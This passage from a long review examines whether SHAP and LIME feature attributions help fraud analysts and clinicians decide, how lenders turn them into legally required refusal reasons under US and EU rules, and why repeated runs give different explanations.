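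The 2021 experiment was also artificial. Half of the payments were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the analysts normally reviewed. The analysts could only approve or decline a payment, whereas in their job they could also escalate it to a senior colleague. Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, so approving a fraudulent $2,000 order lowers it as much as blocking a genuine $20 one.

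Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate, allowed escalation and raised the sample to 500 payments per condition. Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. After consulting the analysts, they counted an approved fraud of $100 as a $300 loss, because it can attract more fraud and bring penalties from card companies. They counted a blocked genuine payment of $100 as an $80 loss, because many customers would try another card or come back later.

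This time the score raised accuracy significantly and cut the average decision time by 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds came from a drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%, since the times include ten minutes for every escalated payment. Lost revenue hardly changed, because the analysts mostly stopped blocking genuine payments and caught no more fraud than before.

Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. SHAP was the first explanation they saw, so they may have spent some of the extra time getting used to the new display.

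The last two rows of the table are placebos. In one, the researchers showed the analysts randomly chosen features, and in the other, features that couldn't matter, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts noticed that something was wrong and rated their confidence and the quality of the information lower than with the real explanations, but their decisions were about as good. The simplest interpretation is that the explanations, real or fake, had little influence on the analysts' decisions. One analyst said in an interview that when an explanation didn't make sense, they stopped using the explanations and worked faster.

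Accuracy is a particularly poor measure in the second experiment, because an analyst who approved every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, better than any result in the table, and caught no fraud. The analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone, compared with 38% to 41% with real explanations. The difference wasn't statistically significant, with only about 75 fraudulent payments in each condition.

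The two experiments had conflicting results on whether the score helps, and too much changed between them to tell why. Analysts who expect one payment in seven to be fraudulent may well do badly when half are. In both experiments, the analysts also went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the later ones. Researchers from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, worked on all three studies discussed so far, so the studies are not fully independent of one another. However, a company in this business would have more reason to want the studies to find a benefit than to want them to miss one.

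### Is the extra confidence automation bias?

Several explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The warning is sensible, but the evidence doesn't show that people relied on the model too much.

When people's confidence rises but their accuracy stays the same, their calibration gets worse if they were already overconfident, but may improve if they were underconfident. They may also become more confident in overruling the model, which is the opposite of automation bias.

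The accuracy figure doesn't settle the matter either, because it can stay the same while people's reliance on the model changes. Imagine a model that is right in 80 cases out of 100:

| | Followed the model when it was right | Overruled the model when it was wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 of 100 |

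In this invented example, people with explanations follow four more correct predictions but accept 16 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 12, so their overall accuracy doesn't change. If the rows were reversed, the explanations would have made people more critical of the model, again with no change in accuracy. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to look separately at the cases in which the model is wrong.

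In the published results from Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, participants were less likely to decide correctly the further the model's score was from the truth, with an odds ratio of 0.19. They may have been following bad scores, or the cases that were hard for the model may have been hard for people too. The figure covers reviews both with and without explanations, so it isn't evidence that explanations made the problem worse.

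The retailer's analysts said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. If they had really become more certain, they should have escalated fewer payments to a senior colleague, but the escalation rate didn't fall. They declined fewer payments when they had SHAP or LIME explanations, but they declined similarly few with the two placebos, so the content of the explanations probably wasn't the cause.

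*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that did separate cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong, though it used explanations in ordinary language, not attribution scores. When the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. Explanations slightly increased the share of decisions in which people followed good advice or rejected bad advice, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but the experiment found no evidence that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

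### Trust, acceptance and accuracy among clinicians

Clinicians generally say that explanations increase their trust. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 studies of clinical decision-support systems, most of which used SHAP or similar methods. Trust and confidence usually rose, but the explanations often took more mental effort and didn't match the way clinicians reason. A typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians.

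Interviews give some idea of where the trust comes from. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other staff liked SHAP's bars and colours. Many also said the results agreed with their experience, though that doesn't make the predictions right. One had expected a particular blood test to matter most and was pleased to see it at the top. Another said they didn't know what a SHAP value was.

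The wording of an explanation also affects how people rate it. In *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians compared a system that displayed raw SHAP output with one that used a language model to turn it into a plain-language account. On average, they rated the raw output 6.39 for clarity and the plain-language account 8.09. They were also more likely to recommend the second system. These are opinions about two whole systems, and the study doesn't show that the clearer account led to better treatment.

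Clinicians who accept most predictions don't necessarily make good decisions, because they may be accepting wrong ones. For a thesis, Orlowska asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to consider predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed to be admitted. The explanations came from SHAP, a decision-tree method and a Bayesian network (a model of how variables depend on one another). The clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions, although only half were correct. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

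That is strong evidence of over-reliance in this small group, but it doesn't show that SHAP caused it, because the figure doesn't compare the clinicians with others who saw predictions alone. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a journal article from the same project, acknowledges that ten clinicians are too few to generalise from. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), a survey of 33 physicians, has the same limitation. It found that 88% considered it important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

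Results are mixed on accuracy, which matters most to patients. In 2018, SHAP's developers tested a system that warned of low blood oxygen during surgery. Five anaesthesiologists judged the risk better with the system than without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the system supplied both a prediction and a SHAP explanation and that no group received the prediction alone, so the whole improvement could have come from the prediction.

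The confidence a model displays can strongly affect people's decisions. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested different amounts of explanation with 28 healthcare professionals diagnosing breast cancer. When the system displayed high confidence, participants trusted it more, relied on it too much and made less accurate diagnoses. When it displayed low confidence, they agreed with it less and took longer. Attributions usually appear next to a confidence score, so if an experiment changes both together, researchers can't tell which one people are responding to.

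Some explanations have made decisions worse. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) describe earlier research in which explanations of incorrect predictions led to poorer choices of antidepressants. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged medical images. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendation sometimes did more harm than good, possibly because people were persuaded simply by being given an explanation.

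### Explanations that people can check

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments used the wrong kind. An explanation should help if it lets someone check a prediction faster than they could work out the answer themselves. For example, a radiologist who sees a mark around a suspected fracture can look at that part of the bone and catch the mistake if there is no fracture.

The retailer's analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they wanted an easy way to check an explanation against other parts of the transaction data, or against the way their team normally made decisions. They also wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been in the past. The heart specialists similarly asked for normal ranges beside the SHAP bars, so that they could see at once whether a test result was unusual.

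There is some support from radiology for the idea that attributions improve decisions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the image in front of them than with explanations based on typical examples. But this comparison doesn't show that either kind of explanation is better than a prediction alone. The radiologists were also largely unaware of how the explanations affected their trust and reliance, which is odd if the benefit came from deliberate checking.

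Attributions for tabular data are harder to check than a mark on an X-ray. If a loan officer sees that income added 40 points to an applicant's score, the officer can compare the income with a payslip and may find that someone typed an extra zero. But the payslip doesn't show whether that income should add 40 points. To judge that, the officer would have to know how often similar applicants repay their loans, which is what the model was supposed to estimate. Easy checks are therefore better at catching errors in the data than errors in the model.

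Access to the data didn't measurably help participants in the experiments on risk decisions. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, participants could look up every feature's value and compare it with other cases, but they were no more accurate with explanations than without. At least some of the retailer's analysts checked the values in the explanations against the transaction, which may be partly why they slowed down.

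People may also follow an AI's suggestions without checking them. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that users often followed an AI's wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think. Experience may also affect how much explanations help. The same paper describes a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts saw no significant benefit. An explanation can draw a beginner's attention to something an expert would have seen anyway, but a beginner is less likely to notice when the explanation points to the wrong thing.

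The retailer's analysts also said that in their normal work they regularly hear which of their decisions turned out to be wrong. The experiment gave them no such feedback and only a short time with each type of explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest training users with an explanation and reviewing their mistakes before measuring its effect, since people might learn when to pay attention to it.

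## Can attributions serve as the reasons given to customers and regulators?

Lenders can use attributions to find the reasons for refusing a loan, provided that the model made the decision and the applicant is compared with a sensible group. US and EU rules don't name a tool for finding reasons. They require reasons for the decision, while SHAP explains only the model's score.

### "55% of the decision"

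Bhatt and colleagues interviewed a company they call Organization A, which explains credit-risk models for financial institutions. An institution's data scientists train a model to the accuracy they want. Before launch, risk analysts stress-test the model and review its Shapley values to see whether it relies on the features a person would use. After launch, loan officers look at the model's output and decide whether to override it. Organization A then generates Shapley values for the case.

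Customer-support staff can use these values when someone asks about a loan decision. They see each feature's percentage contribution and its sign. In Bhatt and colleagues' example, a customer would hear that age accounted for 55% of the decision and "positively correlated with the predicted outcome". Applicants did not see the scores at the time, though Organization A hoped to share them eventually.

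A feature's percentage is the absolute value of its Shapley value divided by the sum of the absolute values for all features. This percentage can mislead. In the lending model, suppose the lender approves anyone who scores at least 50, and the four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 45. An applicant with high income and high debt scores 50. Measured against all applicants, income contributes +17.5 points and debt −12.5, which add up to the 5 points above average. The absolute values add up to 30, so income's share is 58% and debt's is 42%.

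Income alone decided whether this applicant got the loan. Everyone with a high income scores 50 or 80 and gets the loan, and everyone with a low income scores 20 or 30 and doesn't. Debt changes the score but never the decision, so a support agent would be wrong to tell the applicant that income had decided 58% of it. The Shapley values show only that, compared with applicants in general, this person's income raised the score by 17.5 points and their debt lowered it by 12.5.

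The word "correlated" is also a mistake. A correlation describes a pattern across many people, while the sign of a Shapley value shows whether one person's feature value raised or lowered that person's score. A low income gets a negative Shapley value even though income and score are positively correlated.

### How a lender turns scores into reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending, gives people who are refused credit a right to know why. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons, and these must be the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

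The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for refusing credit. Both suit a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either people who scored at or just above the pass mark or all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons. If people who barely passed averaged 40 points for income and 35 for debt, and the refused applicant got 15 and 30, the applicant is 25 points short on income and 5 points short on debt.

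For a scorecard, SHAP gives exactly these shortfalls if the lender uses the comparison group as the background dataset and computes marginal SHAP values. Each factor in a scorecard adds the same number of points whichever factors are already present, so averaging over the orders in which factors are added doesn't change its contribution. Its SHAP value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the group's average.

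A boosted-tree model has no separate points for income, so the lender can't do the CFPB's subtraction directly. SHAP offers a natural substitute, in three steps:

1. Choose a comparison group and use it as the background dataset.
2. Compute the applicant's SHAP values, discard the features that raised the score, and rank the rest from the most negative.
3. Translate the top few into reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "length of residence".

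The first step can change the reasons. Suppose an applicant with a low income and high debt applies to the same lender and scores 20. The people who just pass have a high income and high debt, and they score 50.

| Comparison group | Group's average score | SHAP value for income | SHAP value for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | 50 | −30 | 0 |
| All applicants | 45 | −17.5 | −7.5 |

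Low income is the only reason for refusal when the applicant is compared with people who just passed. A comparison with all applicants adds high debt as a second reason, even though this lender would have refused the applicant with low debt too. The first comparison explains this decision better, but the CFPB accepts either.

Lenders also have to choose how to group features when translating attributions into reason codes, because one code may cover several features. Suppose income has a SHAP value of −10, and total debt, card balances and number of loans have −6, −5 and −4. Income comes first if the lender ranks each feature separately, but debt comes first, with −15, if the lender adds up the three debt features before ranking. The commentary contains no rule for grouping features, and a lender could claim that either list reports the main reason.

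The CFPB allows "any other method" that gives substantially similar results to its own two. A lender can easily check this for a scorecard, but with a tree model there may be no official answer to compare SHAP with. SHAP and another tool may also rank the reasons differently, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which included a survey of people who use such tools, found no official or consistent method for resolving these disagreements. Even the same sampling-based tool can put a different reason first when it is run again.

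### What the notice has to contain

A refusal notice requires less detail than Organization A's percentages. The lender has to name the principal factors, but not how much each one contributed. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, and the applicant may not learn what to change.

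The CFPB is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was one, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. Many practitioners customise explanations, and this rule limits how far they can go. A lender that refuses someone because of a coincidental pattern in the data has to disclose the factor, so it is better to remove such patterns before launch.

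The accuracy rule also affects which kind of Shapley value a lender should use. Marginal values are zero for a feature that the model ignores, but conditional values can be nonzero if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. The CFPB requires reasons from a credit-scoring system to relate only to factors scored in that system. A lender that listed the features with the top conditional values in a notice could break this rule by citing a factor the system never scored.

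Even a perfect explanation of the model may give the wrong reasons if the model was only part of the process. The CFPB distinguishes several cases:

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed the credit score | The factors scored |
| The applicant passed the score, but a person then refused the loan | The factors that the person reviewed |
| The score fell in a grey area, and a person then refused the loan | Both the score and the person's review |
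| A fixed rule triggered an automatic refusal, for example because of a bankruptcy | The factor that triggered the rule |

Shapley values can supply all the reasons only in the first case. Loan officers at Organization A's clients may override the model. If an officer refuses an applicant whom the model would have approved, the Shapley values explain only the model's score. The lender has to record the officer's reasons at the time, because no attribution tool can recover them later.

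The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that uses a credit bureau's score in refusing credit to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually up to four. The CFPB doesn't accept those factors as a replacement for the lender's own reasons. If the lender refuses someone because of overdue debts in their credit history, the notice must say so. A SHAP ranking with "credit bureau score" at the top would need more work to meet that standard.

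### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The CFPB addressed complex models directly in two circulars, which it has since withdrawn. Under the first, from 2022, lenders had to give accurate and specific reasons even when they used a black-box model, according to the law firm WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. The second, from 2023, was about the checklist of common reasons on the CFPB's sample forms. The bureau's answer, reproduced by Compliance Alliance, was that lenders could not rely on the checklist if it didn't contain the real reasons.

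The CFPB withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 it withdrew together. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes Russell Vought, then the bureau's acting director, as writing that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

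Lenders would be unwise to read the withdrawal of the circulars as permission to give vague reasons. The circulars interpreted the Act and Regulation B, and withdrawing them repealed neither. The regulation itself requires specific reasons, and neither its wording on reasons nor the commentary makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. Lenders have lost a plain statement of how the bureau would apply the rule to machine learning, and they may now face less pressure from the bureau to follow it.

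### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors mainly care whether a model is sound, and their rules have also loosened. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The three agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

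The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They may still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers conventional statistical models and AI models such as boosted-tree credit scoring models, but excludes generative AI and AI agents.

Attribution tools have a modest place in the regulators' guidance. Banks traditionally judge whether a model is conceptually sound by examining the theory behind it. For some models, the regulators suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. They don't say which measures to use or how good the results need to be. Attributions can't show whether a model's predictions come true. The guidance treats comparing predictions with real outcomes as a separate part of validation, and also recommends continued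 monitoring.

The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. Research has shown that attributions can be made to look benign, so an auditor should not rely on the provider's explanations alone. Independent checks are especially difficult when a bank buys a model from a vendor, who may not share the code, data or methods. The bank is still responsible for understanding the model and checking how well it performs.

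Regulators may set more specific expectations later. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI. By June, supervisors had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

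### Explanations under EU law

EU law gives people two overlapping rights. One, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to automated decisions that use personal data. Articles 13 to 15, as quoted by Bhatt and colleagues, entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences for them.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a person can ask whoever used the AI system to explain what role it played in the decision-making procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful". The right has several conditions:

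- The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, as the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope notes.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Other EU law must not already provide the same right, so the article may add little where the GDPR applies.

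A list of Shapley values would probably not be enough under Article 86. It could help identify the main elements of a decision, but it doesn't describe the system's role, such as whether a loan officer reviewed the score or simply accepted it. The explanation also has to be clear to the person who receives it. Many data scientists misread SHAP plots, so a borrower is unlikely to understand one without help.

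It is unclear whether borrowers can use this right yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions to the general date in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended timetable. Read literally, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, and a borrower could reply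 that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III and that legislators chose not to postpone the article.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the right to explanation to be easier to use. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes guidelines under which companies would give explanations without being asked. People who didn't get a proper explanation could then file a complaint.

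## Why can two runs explain the same prediction differently?

A lender that takes the reasons in its refusal notices from SHAP values might give different reasons if it ran the same program twice. Hwang and colleagues describe a German loan applicant to whom a neural network gave a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. One run of KernelSHAP ranked loan size, the applicant's existing credit and loan length highest. Another run, for the same model, applicant and prediction, ranked savings, the state of the current account and credit history highest.

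Two runs of LIME or KernelSHAP can explain the same prediction differently because both tools use random samples. Explanations can also change because a company has retrained its model, in which case the new scores may correctly describe a model that works differently. Or someone may have prepared the data differently, for example by replacing exact ages with age bands. All of this can happen with a single tool, so it is a separate problem from disagreement between tools.

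### Random copies in LIME

LIME makes a new random set of altered copies of the input every time it runs. For tables, it draws each feature's value from a bell curve with the same average and spread as that feature has in the training data, independently of the other features (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020, *Statistical stability indices for LIME*).

An explanation can depend on which rows are drawn. Suppose a tiny sample for the lending model contains the row of the applicant who scored 80 and only two of the other three possible rows.

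| Row missing from the sample | LIME score for income | LIME score for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 50 | 30 |
| High income, high debt | 50 | 10 |
| Low income, low debt | 30 | 30 |

Debt looks as important as income in one run and a fifth as important in another. The scores differ because LIME fits a straight line to a lending model that isn't linear, and the best line depends on where the sampled points fall. If the model were linear, all three samples would give the same scores. LIME normally uses thousands of copies, so the differences are smaller in practice, but they have the same cause.

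Many users run LIME once and never notice that its explanations can vary between runs. Visani and colleagues proposed two indices for measuring this variation, both calculated from several runs on the same prediction. The Variables Stability Index measures whether the runs select the same features. Suppose two runs select income, debt and age, and a third selects income, debt and postcode. One pair of runs shares all three features and the other two pairs share two out of three, so the index is the average of 100%, 67% and 67%, or 78%. The Coefficients Stability Index measures whether a feature's scores in different runs are close enough to count as equal. Users need both indices because LIME could select the same features every time and still give them very different scores.

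LIME's width setting, σ, has a large effect on stability. With a narrow width, only copies close to the applicant count, and a line fitted to a few points close together can easily tilt either way. A wide setting gives steadier scores, but they describe a larger region in which a straight line may fit badly. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) demonstrates this trade-off on a simple curve and introduces a tool to manage it. The user chooses how well the linear model must fit, and the tool searches for the largest width that achieves that fit. The search takes extra computing time, and in the paper's example it tried 60 widths. The best width also differed between two people in an American health survey, which suggests that no single setting suits every prediction.

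LIME also becomes less stable as the input is divided into more parts. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a neural network that sorts scanned documents. They measured how closely repeated runs agreed when ranking a page's regions, where 1 means the same order every time. Agreement averaged 0.43 when a standard image program divided the page into patches of similar pixels, and 0.93 when the regions were blocks of text. Using more altered copies of the page improved agreement, but pages with more regions needed more copies.

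A plain grid of 16 rectangles gave the steadiest rankings, at 0.98. But it was worse than the text blocks at finding the regions that restored the model's confidence when the researchers uncovered them on a blank page. Dividing the input into a few large pieces is an easy way to get stable rankings, but a more stable explanation isn't necessarily more faithful.

### Random rows and groups in SHAP

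KernelSHAP users often pick the background rows at random, and when there are many features, the program tests only a sample of the possible feature groups.

The background rows can matter a great deal if there are only a few. Suppose the lender's four kinds of applicant are equally common, and consider again the applicant with a high income and low debt.

| Background | SHAP value for income | SHAP value for debt |
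|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of applicant | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| Two rows: low income with high debt, low income with low debt | 45 | 10 |
| Two rows: low income with high debt, high income with high debt | 20 | 25 |

With the last background, debt receives a larger attribution than income. One of the two people in that background has the same high income as the applicant, so income can't explain any of the difference between that person's prediction and the applicant's.

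TreeSHAP produces the same scores every time for a fixed model and background, but the scores can change if the user draws new background rows.

Hwang and colleagues measured the variation with 100 background rows, as SHAP's own tutorials often use. They trained decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network on four datasets about credit, income and diabetes. They then kept each trained model fixed, ran the explainer five times with different background rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table shows how often KernelSHAP's top feature changed for one of the neural networks, FT-Transformer.

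| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different leading features | People whose leading feature changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The figures for Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting which borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments, are alarming but not typical. On the other two datasets in the table, most people had the same leading feature in all five runs.

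The researchers couldn't fully control the sampling of feature groups, so they don't attribute all of the variation to the background rows. The rows were probably the main cause for Give Me Some Credit, which has only ten features, because KernelSHAP had enough runs to test all 1,024 groups. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 groups, of which KernelSHAP tested about a thousand. Even when the researchers kept the background fixed by using all 790 training rows, the three leading features still differed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks, presumably because of the group sampling.

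The problem was worse in a medical dataset with 278 features. KernelSHAP kept ten features in each explanation, and two runs typically shared only about half of them.

### Small changes in scores, large changes in rank

A common way to compare two explanations is to treat each list of scores as a point in space and measure the straight-line distance between the points. This distance can be small even when the features change rank. Suppose income and debt score 0.050 and 0.048 in one run, and 0.047 and 0.051 in the next. The distance is only about 0.004, but the leading feature has changed from income to debt.

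Hwang and colleagues counted a distance as large if it exceeded what they would expect from dividing the same total partly at random. By their formula, this limit is about 0.125 for a model with ten features. Almost no pair of runs exceeded it on any dataset, but for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, 49% of pairs had different features in the top three.

Which measure matters depends on how the explanation is used. A developer may not care if two nearly tied features swap places, but a lender that gives only a few reasons for a refusal has to, because a tiny change in a score can decide whether a feature is given as a reason.

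Explanations can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. They generally varied more for predictions between 40% and 60% than for those above 90% or below 10%. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the explanations of confident predictions were sometimes as unstable or more so. This may be partly because only 6.7% of the borrowers fell seriously behind. If the base value is 7% and the model predicts 3%, SHAP divides only four percentage points among ten features, so many of the scores will be nearly tied and a little noise can reorder them.

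Summarising the background with K-means, a clustering algorithm, keeps the scores nearly the same between runs because the algorithm finds similar representative rows each time. Hwang and colleagues compared these scores with ones computed using all 36,000 training rows as the background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from this reference in 89% of comparisons with K-means, but in only 6% with randomly chosen rows. The K-means scores aren't necessarily wrong, because changing the background changes what the prediction is compared with. But a user who checked only whether the scores were stable wouldn't know how far they were from the full-data scores.

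### Retraining the model

Two models can be equally accurate and rely on different features, so retraining can change an explanation even if the predictions barely change. Hwang and colleagues also retrained their models with different random seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. On the two smaller datasets, retraining usually changed the explanations more than re-running KernelSHAP did, but on the two larger ones it changed them less. According to *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (2025), the relevance scores for individual words in language models are also sensitive to randomness in training.

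Explanations can change after retraining even without any randomness. For *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 logistic regressions, a simple kind of linear classifier, to tell tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Each model used one of 100 splits of the patients into training and test sets, and one of 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small. Each combination has only one best model, and SHAP always gives that model the same scores, so any difference between SHAP explanations within a split came from the penalty strength.

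Models with strong and weak penalties differed in average accuracy by just 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. In the LIME results, the gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 splits, and never for the weakly penalised ones. CCK was in the top 50 in two splits for the strongly penalised models and 87 for the weakly penalised ones. The top genes in the SHAP results also changed with the penalty.

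Researchers often train models with a range of settings and average the explanations, hoping for a more reliable list. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each did this twice, once with mostly strong penalties and once with weak ones. The two sets of models differed in average accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. Each simulated researcher set aside 25 genes that all the models tended to rank highly, then picked the ten best remaining candidates for laboratory work from each average. The two lists shared 2.4 genes on average.

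Averaging can also produce a list that describes none of the models. With a more ordinary range of penalties, 43 of the 50 researchers got a list that combined the characteristic genes of strongly and weakly penalised models more fully than any model they had trained. Nobody had tested how accurate a model using that combination would be.

The strongly penalised models were consistently more accurate, but only by a fifth of a percentage point, which is a weak reason to prefer their genes over another set as the biological explanation. How much explanations differ between runs also depends on the type of model. Boosted trees that Bensmail trained with different random seeds mostly agreed on one explanation.

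### Preparing the data differently

Data scientists often replace exact numbers with bands, a step called binning. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested how binning affects explanations of a random forest that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Patel kept the trained model fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. With three bands of equal width, every age under about 41 was replaced with 29.2.

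Any change in the scores could have been sampling noise, so Patel also re-ran each explainer on the exact ages with different random seeds. The table shows the change in age's score from binning divided by the change from re-running.

| Age bands | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.15 |
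| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

Binning changed KernelSHAP's score by more than the noise in all six cases, but LIME's in only two. LIME's scores varied much more from run to run, so binning had to have a larger effect to stand out, and the lower count doesn't mean LIME is more reliable. The ratios for KernelSHAP may also be somewhat high. Patel seems to have used the same 40 background rows throughout, so the noise would not include the variation Hwang and colleagues got by drawing new rows.

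Some of the change is also legitimate, because the model received a different age and a correct explanation should reflect that. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bands, the SHAP value for age changed by more than normal noise while the predicted class stayed the same. Checking that predictions stay the same after a change in data preparation is therefore not enough to show that the explanations do too.

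The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three usually stayed the same. Binning would therefore matter more to a support agent who tells a customer that age accounted for 55% of a decision than to a lender that only lists its main reasons. Patel tested only one feature, one dataset and one model, so these effects may be larger or smaller in other cases.

By default, LIME's Python package divides each continuous feature into four bins and scores the bin rather than the exact value, so users may be binning their data without knowing it. Patel turned this off for the main experiment.

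### When the model itself answers at random

The lending model always gives the same applicant the same score, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. The value function v(S) can then vary between runs, and the Shapley values may not add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline.

Suppose the lender gets the credit score from a language model instead. When the prompt mentions only the high income, the model returns 50 the first time and 54 the second. If income comes first, the score rises from 20 to 50, so income is credited with 30. The program then queries the model with income alone again, gets 54, and credits debt with the rise from 54 to 80, which is 26. If debt comes first, debt is credited with 10 and income with 50, as before. The averages are 40 for income and 18 for debt, which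 add up to 58, although the gap between the starting score of 20 and the final score of 80 is 60.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes two ways to deal with this. In one, the program can save the model's first answer for each group of features and reuse it whenever that group comes up again. The scores then add up, and a prompt with ten features needs 1,024 answers instead of 10,240. But the user sees only one set of scores and may think the model behaves more predictably than it does.

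The program can instead run the model several times for each group and average the outputs. This makes the scores steadier, but averaging 20 outputs takes 20 times as many model runs as using one. The scores still won't add up exactly unless the program also saves each average and reuses it.

Naudot and colleagues tried these methods on GPT-4.1 mini, asking it to name a disease from a list of symptoms. Scores computed from saved answers stayed close to those computed from fresh ones. They tested only one model, with its randomness set low, so the difference could be larger for a model that gives more varied answers.

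### What steadier explanations cost

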